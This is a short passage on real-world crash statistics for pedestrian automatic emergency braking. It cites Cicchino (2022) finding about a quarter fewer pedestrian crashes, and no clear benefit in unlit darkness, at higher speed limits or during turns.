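Crash statistics cover a much wider range of conditions than a test track. Cicchino (2022), also at the insurers' institute, found that cars with emergency braking for pedestrians had roughly a quarter fewer crashes with pedestrians than cars without it. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. In some of these situations, better headlights or earlier braking might help as much as a better classifier, but crash records contain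 no camera images that could show which was lacking.
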